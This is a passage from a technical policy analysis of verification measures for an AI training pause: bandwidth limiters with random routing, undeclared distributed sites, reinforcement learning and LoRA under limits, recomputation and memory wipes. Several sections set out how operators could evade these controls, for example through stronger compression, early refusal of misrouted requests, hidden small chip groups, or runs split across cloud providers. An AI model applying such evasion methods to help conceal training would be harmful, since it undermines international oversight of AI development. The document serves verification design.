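At 8 bytes per parameter, the training state takes up 480 TB. A rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory on its accelerators, or 30.5 TB including the slower memory attached to its ordinary processors, so the operator would have to spread successive layers across at least 16 racks and pass intermediate results from one to the next.

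The second part of the design, random routing, is meant to stop these results from reaching the right rack. Pods can't contact each other directly. All incoming traffic goes through a router that serves at least 100 pods and picks one at random for each request. Ordinary users don't notice, because every pod runs the same model. But an operator who splits a model's layers across pods needs each result to reach a pod that holds the next layers, and the router will usually pick one that holds different layers.

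Outgoing answers return to whoever sent the request, so the operator can collect the results from every pod on an outside computer and send them back in as new requests. Anything that reaches the wrong pod has to be sent again, and each failed attempt uses some of the receiving pod's limited bandwidth.

### Deriving the 350-fold slowdown

The calculation needs five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
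|---|---|---|
| τ₀ | Tokens a pod could train on per second without a limit | 12,000 |
| S | Number of stages the model is divided into | 16 |
| b | Bytes sent per token at each crossing, after compression | 8,192 |
| f | Fraction of pods that hold any given stage | 1/16 |
| β | Bandwidth limit | 125 million bytes per second |

A token has to cross the S − 1 boundaries between stages in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, which makes 2(S − 1) deliveries. The router finds a suitable pod with probability f, so each delivery takes 1/f attempts on average. One token therefore uses up

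2(S − 1) × b ÷ f

bytes of incoming bandwidth across the site. Dividing the bandwidth of each pod by this amount gives the tokens per second that each pod can contribute:

β × f ÷ (2(S − 1) × b).

The slowdown is the unrestricted speed divided by the restricted one:

τ₀ × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × β).

With the values in the table, this is

12,000 × 30 × 8,192 ÷ (1/16 × 125,000,000) ≈ 377.

Lucid Computing gets about 370 because it doesn't round f to 1/16. It rounds this down to 350 for its headline claim. b is based on the assumption that each intermediate result has 16,384 numbers at 2 bytes each and that the operator can compress it fourfold. Without compression, the slowdown would be a factor of about 1,500.

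The fraction f doesn't depend on how the operator arranges the stages. If a pod can hold one-sixteenth of the training state, each part of that state is, on average, in one-sixteenth of the pods. Using more stages makes each one smaller, so a pod can hold more of them, but each token then has to cross more stage boundaries.

Other ways of organising the run would be slower still:

| Method | Traffic | Estimated slowdown |
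|---|---|---|
| Every pod fetches the parameters it lacks at each step | 120 TB per pod per step | At least 100,000 |
| Split model, with copies combining gradients at every step | 3.3 TB of gradients per pod per step | At least 1,000 |
| Split model, with copies exchanging updates rarely | Intermediate results, uncompressed | 1,500 |
| The same, with fourfold compression | Intermediate results | 370 |

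DiLoCo doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces only the exchange between copies. Here the heaviest traffic is inside each copy.

The run would cover 40 trillion tokens and take about 10^27 operations. A site with 10,000 racks, or 720,000 accelerators, would need about four years to complete it. Lucid Computing values the chip time at $50 billion to $100 billion.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

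Like the company's bandwidth figure, this calculation comes from an appendix that an AI research tool generated, and the design is still untested. Lucid Computing calls the rule about repeated deliveries a heuristic. The algebra is correct, but some of the inputs are more doubtful.

The unrestricted speed looks about double what it should be. It is based on a rack performing 720 petaflops (7.2 × 10^17 operations per second) with 8-bit numbers and training achieving 40% of this. Rahman lists the same rack at 162 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, which implies about 324 at 8 bits. NVIDIA's higher figure includes the speedup from a shortcut for matrices in which half the entries are zero, which large training runs don't normally use. With the lower speed, the slowdown falls from about 370 times to 170 times because the unrestricted run would take longer. The secret run would still take four years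 on 10,000 racks, because bandwidth limits its speed.

Better compression could weaken the limit much more. Lucid Computing considers at most eightfold compression of intermediate results, and says that a 140-fold slowdown is possible if this compression works and the model has unusually narrow layers. But the company Pluralis Research reported hundredfold compression with no loss of quality in *Subspace Networks* (2025). It trained models with billions of parameters over connections as slow as 80 Mbps. If the same compression worked at 60 trillion parameters, the slowdown would shrink from 170-fold to about sevenfold.

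That condition is far from certain to hold, because intermediate results are harder to compress than gradients. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that errors in gradients from different copies can cancel out when the copies average them, whereas an error in an intermediate result goes straight into the next layer's calculation. The Pluralis method also restricts the values the model's parameters can take and needs a modified training algorithm. The 2026 paper's method instead lets each stage learn its own compressed format during training. A verifier should regard such progress as one of the main threats to the limit, since the slowdown falls in direct proportion to the bytes sent.

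Lucid Computing estimates that without periodic reshuffles, an operator could also cut the slowdown to as little as a factor of 25 by putting pods with the same layers behind one router.

A simpler trick might work without rearranging anything. Web software can send a short header and wait for permission before sending the rest. A pod with the wrong layers could refuse the request after a few bytes, so a failed attempt would use almost none of the pod's bandwidth limit. To prevent this, the router would have to choose a new pod for every request and count the request's full size against that pod's limit, even if the pod refused it.

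### The pod-memory condition

The two estimates agree much better when they cover the same situation. In Rahman's 10^26 FLOP run at 100 Mbps, each copy of the model is split between two groups, and his figures imply that the chips would work only about 7% of the time, a 15-fold slowdown. Lucid Computing's formula gives the same answer for two stages with fourfold compression and no random routing. Both calculations therefore suggest that slow links seriously hinder training once a model no longer fits in one pod.

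Whether it fits depends on the pod's memory and on the 8 to 16 bytes that each parameter takes up during training:

| Pod | Fast memory | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter | Largest model at 8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1.28 TB | 80 billion | 160 billion |
| 16 GH200s | 2.3 TB | 144 billion | 288 billion |
| 50 A100s | 4 TB | 250 billion | 500 billion |
| Rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators | 13.5 TB | 840 billion | 1.7 trillion |
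| The same rack, including ordinary memory | 30.5 TB | 1.9 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

A rack that can serve a 6-trillion-parameter model can train one with roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion parameters in its fast memory, or perhaps twice that if it moves part of the training state to slower memory. The actual limits are a little lower because training also needs some working space.

The slowdown increases with size above that point. Applying Lucid Computing's formula with the lower chip speed, all 30.5 TB of memory and fourfold compression gives these results:

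| Parameters | Racks needed to hold one copy | Slowdown at 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 2 | 11 |
| 12 trillion | 4 | 33 |
| 60 trillion | 16 | 170 |

The slowdown figure of 350 therefore applies only to training a model ten times the size of today's largest. An operator who secretly trained another model of the size it already serves would be slowed much less. Lucid Computing says that its design targets models strictly larger than the current frontier, and that negotiators should recalculate the slowdown for smaller increases.

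Researchers are also finding ways to train a model without keeping its whole training state in one place. In SPES, the method in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), each machine stores all the experts of a mixture-of-experts model but trains only some of them. It needs gradients and optimizer records (running averages that guide each update) only for those experts and for the parameters that all experts share. If experts made up 95% of a model and 16 pods divided them equally, each pod would need about a third of the usual memory, so the largest model that fits in a Blackwell rack's fast memory would grow from 1.7 trillion to about 5 trillion parameters.

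SPES trains each expert on fewer tokens, because an expert learns nothing from tokens it receives on a machine that isn't training it. To compensate, SPES periodically merges similar experts early in training.

An older approach avoids storing the full model anywhere. In *DiPaCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a model from shared modules and had each worker train one path through them. With 256 possible paths of 150 million parameters each, it outperformed a conventional one-billion-parameter model after the same number of training steps. Modular methods could greatly weaken the memory condition, but Lucid Computing notes that none has matched the quality of a single large model at the frontier.

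### Models that fit in one pod

Lucid Computing also claims that the router and the bandwidth limit together "deny" runs whose models fit in a pod "any efficient multi-pod scale-out", but its own formula suggests otherwise. The repeated deliveries arise because only a fraction f of the pods can use a given message. In DiLoCo, as Charles and colleagues describe it, every copy of the model receives the same averaged update. All the pods can use it, so f is 1 and the routing penalty disappears.

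The operator would still have to make sure that every pod got the whole update. If it sent the update to random pods as one large message, it would need about 520 deliveries to reach all 100 pods, because many would receive it several times. It could avoid this waste with an erasure code, which turns a file into a long series of pieces, any large enough set of which can rebuild the file. Almost every piece a pod received would then be useful. If a 500 GB update were sent in 1 MB pieces, sending about 0.5% more than the minimum would almost certainly be enough for all 100 pods.

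Suppose an operator with 100 Blackwell racks wants to train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At 4 bits per parameter, an update is 500 GB and takes about 67 minutes to enter or leave a pod at 1 Gbps. The racks can keep training during the transfer if they exchange the model in fragments. With 300 steps between exchanges, each step would last about 13 seconds, and the racks would together process 29 million tokens in each step.

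Combining so many tokens in one step is slightly wasteful. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) called the point where the waste becomes serious the critical batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, confirmed that the data needed to reach a given quality follows

D = D_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit),

where B is the number of tokens per step and D_min is the amount needed with small steps. They found that B_crit grows roughly with the square root of D_min. A similar formula by Zhang and colleagues, which Bergsma and colleagues cite, implies that steps of 29 million tokens would require about 14% more data for this run. The true cost may be lower, because Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates larger steps than ordinary training.

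Averaging 100 separate copies would cause a larger loss, about 40% of the computation by the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted. With these losses, 100 racks would do the work of about 53, and the run would take seven months instead of three and a half. Rahman's more pessimistic assumptions imply an efficiency of about 26% for a similar number of groups, which would extend the run to 14 months.

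A run with more than three times the computation of the largest Llama 3 model would therefore take two to four times as long, but the router would not stop it. Nobody has trained a model this large with 100 separate groups, so an unforeseen problem could make the run much slower.

A mixture-of-experts model of similar size would need more bandwidth for the same computation. Charles and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-V3 would need 1.7 Gbps to keep its chips busy half the time with 300 steps between exchanges. Their estimate didn't include extra compression, and compressing the data to a quarter of its size would bring the requirement well below 1 Gbps.

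A stricter limit would have much more effect. At 1 MB/s, the 500 GB update would take almost six days to arrive, so a seven-month run would allow only about 36 exchanges. The operator would have to cut communication another hundredfold through longer intervals between exchanges or stronger compression. Negotiators who want to restrict models that fit in a pod should therefore concentrate on the bandwidth limit and the pod's memory.

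### Sites that nobody has declared

Everything so far about limiters assumes that inspectors know where the chips are, but in Rahman's scenario the operator hides small groups of them in ordinary buildings. To slow that operator's training run, a government would have to restrict the internet connections of anyone who might own AI chips.

Rahman considers limiting internet bandwidth impractical. A group of 16 H100s costs about $800,000 with its servers and networking, so a fast connection adds almost nothing to the total cost. A run of 10^25 FLOP could need less than 40 Mbps per group, while the average American connection provides 310 Mbps for downloads and 57 Mbps for uploads. Slowing everyone's internet far below those speeds would be extremely unpopular. Monitoring the traffic wouldn't help much either, because the operator could encrypt it, vary its timing and route it through other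 servers.

These objections don't apply to a declared data centre, where the limiter sits on the pod's only outside link and home internet users are unaffected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the field, quotes a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that networking restrictions are "increasingly questionable", since large-scale training can now manage with a hundredth of the bandwidth. But that saving alone would still leave training short of bandwidth at 1 Gbps. Charles and colleagues estimate that ordinary training of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 320 Gbps to keep its chips busy even half the time, and a hundredth of that is more than 3 Gbps. The review also describes how a developer could divide a run between several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold. Limiters at declared sites could obstruct that if all the companies had to install them.

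For undeclared sites, Rahman recommends measures that find the chips or the people who run them. He rated each option against private developers and against governments:

| Measure | Effect on private developers | Effect on governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower internet connections | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
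| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are his judgements, and no measure scores high against a government.

A registry would record who owns each chip and every transfer. It works well against distributed training because that takes more chips than training on an ordinary cluster. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering a coded message from a nearby server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip must be close. Most chips already in use can't do this, and an operator could train on a mixture of old and new ones.

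MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports a change, based on Rahman's work, to the draft treaty. The original rule required registration only above a certain computing power. A group of 50 A100s falls just below that threshold but has 4 TB of memory, three times as much as 16 H100s, so it can hold a larger model. The new rule also requires registration above 1,280 GB of fast memory.

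Rahman estimates that this reduces the largest model an unregistered group can train from 240 billion to 91 billion parameters. The operator would need about five times as many groups to reach the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more. In an earlier summary, MIRI says the cost nearly doubles for frontier-scale models. Either way, the change makes evasion more expensive, but a large company or a government could still afford it.

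More groups also mean more technicians and suppliers, any of whom could report the operation. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty. Inspectors could then visit suspected sites at short notice, as the United States and Russia did at each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. They would have to visit several sites at once, because newer training methods allow a run to continue after losing a group.

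MIRI thinks these measures together make it highly unlikely that an operator could keep such a network secret, but it is considering a network of tens of thousands of groups. By Rahman's later figures, 544 chips in 34 groups could complete a 10^25 FLOP run over 100 Mbps connections. That is about 0.02% of the chips Google alone had in late 2025. A registry would have to be almost perfectly accurate to reveal that they were missing, and a government could probably find a few dozen technicians it trusted to stay silent.

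## Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and small experiments under a limit

A bandwidth limit obstructs pretraining because the pods have to exchange large updates. Some other kinds of training need far less traffic: reinforcement learning after pretraining, fine-tuning that changes a small share of a model's parameters, and experiments on models small enough to train in one pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test how a limit affects any of these.

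### Why reinforcement learning needs little bandwidth

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming exercise. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and only the adjustment needs a backward pass to compute gradients.

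Generation takes up most of the computing time because chips generate tokens slowly, even though generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six. The Blackwell rack in Lucid Computing's example generates only about 100,000 tokens per second. At the chip speeds discussed earlier, each rack could train on roughly 75,000 to 150,000 tokens per second.

Developers also train on only some of the attempts, because many teach the model little. Joshua Clymer, who proposed the 100 KB/s limit, cites an experiment in which results began to worsen when researchers kept only one attempt in 16. At that rate, generation would take more than 90% of the chips' time.

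The pods that generate attempts don't need to communicate with each other, since they only receive tasks and return text. At 2 bytes per token, a rack generating 100,000 tokens per second sends out 200 KB/s. If it scores its own attempts and returns one in 16, the rate falls to 12.5 KB/s, well below every proposed limit. A single pod can adjust the model if the model's training state fits there, and one rack could keep up with the selected attempts from 12 to 24 others.

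### Sending out the new parameters

After an adjustment, the generating pods must receive the new parameters. This transfer is the largest in reinforcement learning, and the one that a limit can slow.

| What each pod receives | Size | At 100 KB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 32 experts in a 100 GB model | 3 GB | 8 hours | 50 minutes | 24 seconds |
| A model with 32 billion parameters, 16-bit | 64 GB | 7.4 days | 18 hours | 8.5 minutes |
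| A model with 6 trillion parameters, 8-bit | 6 TB | 1.9 years | 69 days | 13 hours |

A pod can keep generating with its old parameters while the new ones arrive, but the model may learn badly if the old ones are too far out of date. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning over the internet to train INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters. Contributors' machines generated the attempts, and a central group of chips updated the parameters. In the company's tests, models learned about as well from attempts by a version up to four updates old as from attempts by the current one. Prime Intellect trained the 106-billion-parameter successor, INTELLECT-3, on 512 H200s in an ordinary cluster, so that run did not test slow links.

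Four updates is a useful figure for judging a limit. If a transfer takes time T, a pod's parameters are T old when it starts using them and 2T old when the next set replaces them. For updates that are t apart, attempts stay within k updates of the newest version if the parameters take up no more than

k × t × β ÷ 2,

where β is the bandwidth limit. With an update every 20 minutes and k = 4, this comes to 300 GB at 125 MB/s, 2.4 GB at 1 MB/s and 240 MB at 100 KB/s. Lucid Computing's limit would therefore hardly affect reinforcement learning on a model of 300 billion parameters at 8 bits each, while the two lower limits would force the operator to update much less often or send much less.

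Clymer thinks less frequent updates would be acceptable. He estimates that developers currently update the model every few minutes. Sending 3 GB at 100 KB/s would take about eight hours, which would make updates about 100 times less frequent. He points out that the interval is already growing because models now spend longer on each attempt. But a six-month run with an update every eight hours would contain only about 500 updates, and it is unclear how much a frontier model would improve in so few.

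A strict outbound limit would do little to stop reinforcement learning split across pods, because the parameters travel into the generating pods. An exemption for incoming model files would remove the main obstacle, unless a trusted server admitted only models on an approved list, which would not include a version the operator had produced an hour earlier. Negotiators could also lower the inbound limit for some pods. At the 5.4 MB/s that a rack needs if it reads only text, a 6 TB model would take 13 days to arrive instead of 13 hours.

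### How much of frontier training this covers

Companies seldom publish how they divide computing power between the stages of training. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that, for DeepSeek-V3.2, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning, used more than 10% as much computing power as pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing power as pretraining. Both figures are old for a fast-moving field, and outsiders can't check them. They suggest that the share of computing power used after pretraining differs widely between companies and can be large.

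Reinforcement learning still needs a pretrained model to start from, so a limit that blocked new pretraining would confine developers to improving the models they already had. How much that would hold them back depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve an existing model, which nobody can yet predict with confidence.

### Fine-tuning a small share of the parameters

LoRA, the method of training a small add-on instead of the whole model, reduces both traffic and memory. A layer of a model multiplies its input by a large matrix W. In LoRA, the developer leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

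W + B × A.

If W has d rows and d columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. B and A together contain 2 × d × r numbers, compared with d² in W. For the largest Llama 3 model, d is 16,384. With r = 16, B and A add about 524,000 numbers for each d × d matrix, or 0.2% of the matrix's 268 million.

At the same proportion throughout the model, the add-on would have about 800 million parameters and take up 1.6 GB. Sending it to a pod would take 27 minutes at 1 MB/s, compared with 9.4 days for the full model. At 125 MB/s it would take 13 seconds, about as long as one training step. Pods could then average their gradients at every step, as in ordinary data parallelism, and lose only about half their speed.

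The operator may not need several pods. The parameters that LoRA leaves unchanged need no gradients or optimizer records, so they take up 2 bytes each during training instead of 16. Llama 3's 405 billion parameters would fill 810 GB, and the LoRA add-on's training state would fill another 13 GB. A pod of 16 H100s has 1,280 GB of memory, which leaves working space. Because the run fits in one pod, a limit on bandwidth between pods can't affect it. LoRA is better suited to adapting a model than to teaching it large amounts of new material, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin want researchers to find out whether it could replace ordinary pretraining.

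### Experiments that fit inside a pod

AI companies also use many of their chips to compare training methods on small models. Each experiment can run in a single pod, and only the results have to leave the pod.

Clymer suggests that a developer could train a GPT-3-sized model on every rack of about 100 GPUs every few hours, which looks far too optimistic. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took OpenAI about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. A hundred H100s, each working at the speed Meta achieved, would need three months to perform that many.

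Smaller models are still useful for research. In one day, the same rack could train a model with about 5 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and even a pod of 16 H100s could train one with 2 billion. Charles and colleagues used models of up to 2.4 billion parameters for most of their work on DiLoCo. Developers could therefore still study better ways of training under a limit, but they would have more trouble confirming that a method worked on a frontier model, because that test needs a large run.

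### Why Clymer doubts that a limit is enough

Clymer argues in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* (2026) that restrictions on communication might hardly slow reinforcement learning. Most of the work is inference, which the agreement permits, and the rest, adjusting the model, needs only a small group of well-connected chips. He assumes that inspectors might fail to account for about 5% of a country's computing power, since intelligence agencies' past estimates of weapons stocks had a median error of about 15%. That 5% could be enough to make the adjustments.

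The argument depends on the bandwidth as well as on the uncounted chips. At 100 KB/s, it holds only if developers can split a model into parts of a few gigabytes or update it rarely without losing much quality. At 125 MB/s, it holds without either assumption for models of up to a few hundred billion parameters.

Clymer names three additions, any one of which he thinks would make this kind of training impractical with current methods:

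| Addition | His threshold |
|---|---|
| Recomputing a sample of outputs | Less than 0.01% of output left unexplained |
| Wiping the chips' memory | Every few minutes |
| Proving that declared work fills the machines | More than 95% of their computing capacity or memory accounted for |

He guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, or much less if AI systems could quickly invent new training methods. He first wrote that none of the three was clearly feasible at short notice. In a later note, after further discussions, he thought that developing them quickly was feasible, that recomputation and a proof based on memory would probably work, and that prototypes of some of them would appear within a few months.

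### Recomputing a sample of the work

In recomputation, the operator declares which model and software a pod runs, and inspectors choose some of the requests recorded by network taps to be run again. If a different model produced the original answer, the results won't match. This would expose answers generated during reinforcement learning, because the model's parameters keep changing and no longer match the declared ones.

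Rounding makes an exact match difficult. A chip stores each number with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. That can change which word the model outputs. According to Clymer, prototypes at the time had to tolerate differences in about 1% of output, a hundred times his threshold.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that widely used inference software gives repeatable results if the checker knows the type of chip, the exact parameters, how the operator divided the model, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while the model is running. With this information, Cankaya reproduced the results of several types of NVIDIA GPU in software, without the same hardware. The test used a model with 4 billion parameters, and the emulator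 is not yet optimized for speed.

Another approach is to compute with whole numbers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an engine that does this and gets identical results on ordinary processors and GPUs. The paper compares the engine's speed only with a slower version of the same engine, so it is unknown how much speed a company that serves many users would lose by adopting it.

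With exact matches, inspectors would need to check only a small sample. Cankaya calculates that if they check 3,000 random pieces of work and find no fault, they can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the total is false. By the same formula, Clymer's threshold of 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks, however large the site. At 1,000 tokens each, that is as much text as one Blackwell rack generates in five minutes.

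### Wiping the memory

Regular wipes would erase any parameters that an operator had gradually sent into a pod. They would also interrupt experiments, since a rack of 100 H100s could train a model of only about 300 million parameters in five minutes.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes early tests of a memory-wiping method that doesn't require the verifier to trust the machine. The verifier sends a short random key, and the machine uses it to calculate enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A machine that had kept something else in its memory would have to recalculate the missing value. This takes at least 65,536 calculations because each value depends on a long chain of earlier ones. The processor in the test could do only about 41,000 in a millisecond.

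The first version calculated about 2,000 times as many values as it stored, so filling 130 GB would have taken 61 hours. Amodo Design reduced the estimated time for a whole Blackwell compute tray to 43 minutes by dividing the memory into sections and filling them in parallel. Disks are much slower. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB/s averaged about 160 MB/s over a full write, so wiping a system with 15 TB of disks could take more than 24 hours. The 43-minute and 24-hour figures are projections from smaller tests.

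Forty-three minutes is much longer than Clymer's "every few minutes", but the interval he needs depends on the bandwidth limit. The table shows how much data an operator could send into a pod between wipes.

| Time between wipes | At 100 KB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 125 MB/s | Share of time spent on 43-minute wipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 MB | 300 MB | 37.5 GB | Impossible |
| 8 hours | 2.9 GB | 29 GB | 3.6 TB | 9% |
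| 24 hours | 8.6 GB | 86 GB | 10.8 TB | 3% |

At 100 KB/s, a 3 GB set of parameters takes slightly more than eight hours to arrive, so a wipe every eight hours would just stop it from arriving in full. At 125 MB/s, the set arrives in 24 seconds, so even a wipe every minute would not stop it. Wipes therefore add little to a bandwidth limit unless the limit is strict.

Operators would probably have to remove the disks from their pods to make wipes practical. The pods would then have no local copy of the approved model, so operators would need a supervised fast connection to reload it after each wipe.

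A wipe also has to cover every connected device at once, or the machine could move data to a device that isn't being wiped. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe can tell from the response time whether an answer came from a server's own memory or from a neighbour's. Disconnecting the servers during the test would avoid this problem. Some memory has to hold the software that performs the wipe, which Amodo Design expects to take less than about 1 GB. If that figure applies to each tray, the 18 trays in a rack could together keep up to about 18 GB, six times the size of Clymer's 3 GB set.

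### Showing that declared work fills the machines

Clymer's third addition builds on recomputation. Inspectors estimate how much computing time and memory the declared requests should have taken and compare the total with the machines' capacity. A large gap would mean the chips had been idle or had done something else.

Demand for AI services rises and falls during the day, which can leave chips idle. A pod that was half idle at night would fail a 95% test even if its operator had followed every rule. The operator could switch off unused chips under supervision, or use extra electricity to run work that inspectors can check. The estimate also has to be accurate to within 5%, but inference speed varies with the length of the requests and the number processed together.

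Filling the memory avoids some of this. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* proposes making a machine keep all its spare memory full of the verifier's data and answer frequent questions about it, which in theory leaves no room for other work. The method looks most workable for a machine that should be idle. For one running a model, the proposed protocol relies on a kind of cryptography that would slow the work enormously. The author calls the ideas unpolished and thinks the document probably contains major errors. According to Cankaya, other researchers were working on this kind of accounting but had not yet published their results.

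### Privacy and progress

A bandwidth limiter can work without access to the model or to users' messages. Wipes keep most of that advantage, because the verifier sees only data that it can calculate from its own key. However, they take up computing time and require close control over the machines' software.

Recomputation exposes much more, because some computer has to receive both the model and the users' requests. Cankaya proposes keeping the work inside the operator's building. At least three separate sets of computers, trusted respectively by the operator, the verifier and a third party, would repeat each calculation and release a verdict only if they agreed. He warns that a leak of even a few bits from these computers could matter, whereas a pod can safely leak kilobits per second.

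Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that risk because they let the operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private contents, but they are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, thousands of times longer than the processing itself. At that rate, proving 30,000 samples would take 280 A100s a day. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they don't yet reproduce the exact rounding of ordinary GPU calculations.

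Governments worried mainly about reinforcement learning could therefore start with a low inbound limit, a list of approved models and daily wipes, and add recomputation if they could agree on a secure place to do it. This combination would have little effect on short experiments.

Prototypes have advanced unevenly. Lucid Computing reports that Amodo's review of the field found significant progress on the underlying methods but rated the security of recomputation servers "not on track". Nobody had begun trying to defeat a recomputation system. Lucid Computing plans to build one for a government-funded research institute to attack, in an 18-month project that will start with two servers of eight H100s. The institute will design the attacks without showing them to the company first, and the partners have promised to publish failures as well as successes. The project also aims to estimate computation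 from power use to within 10%, which would still be too imprecise for Clymer's 95% test.
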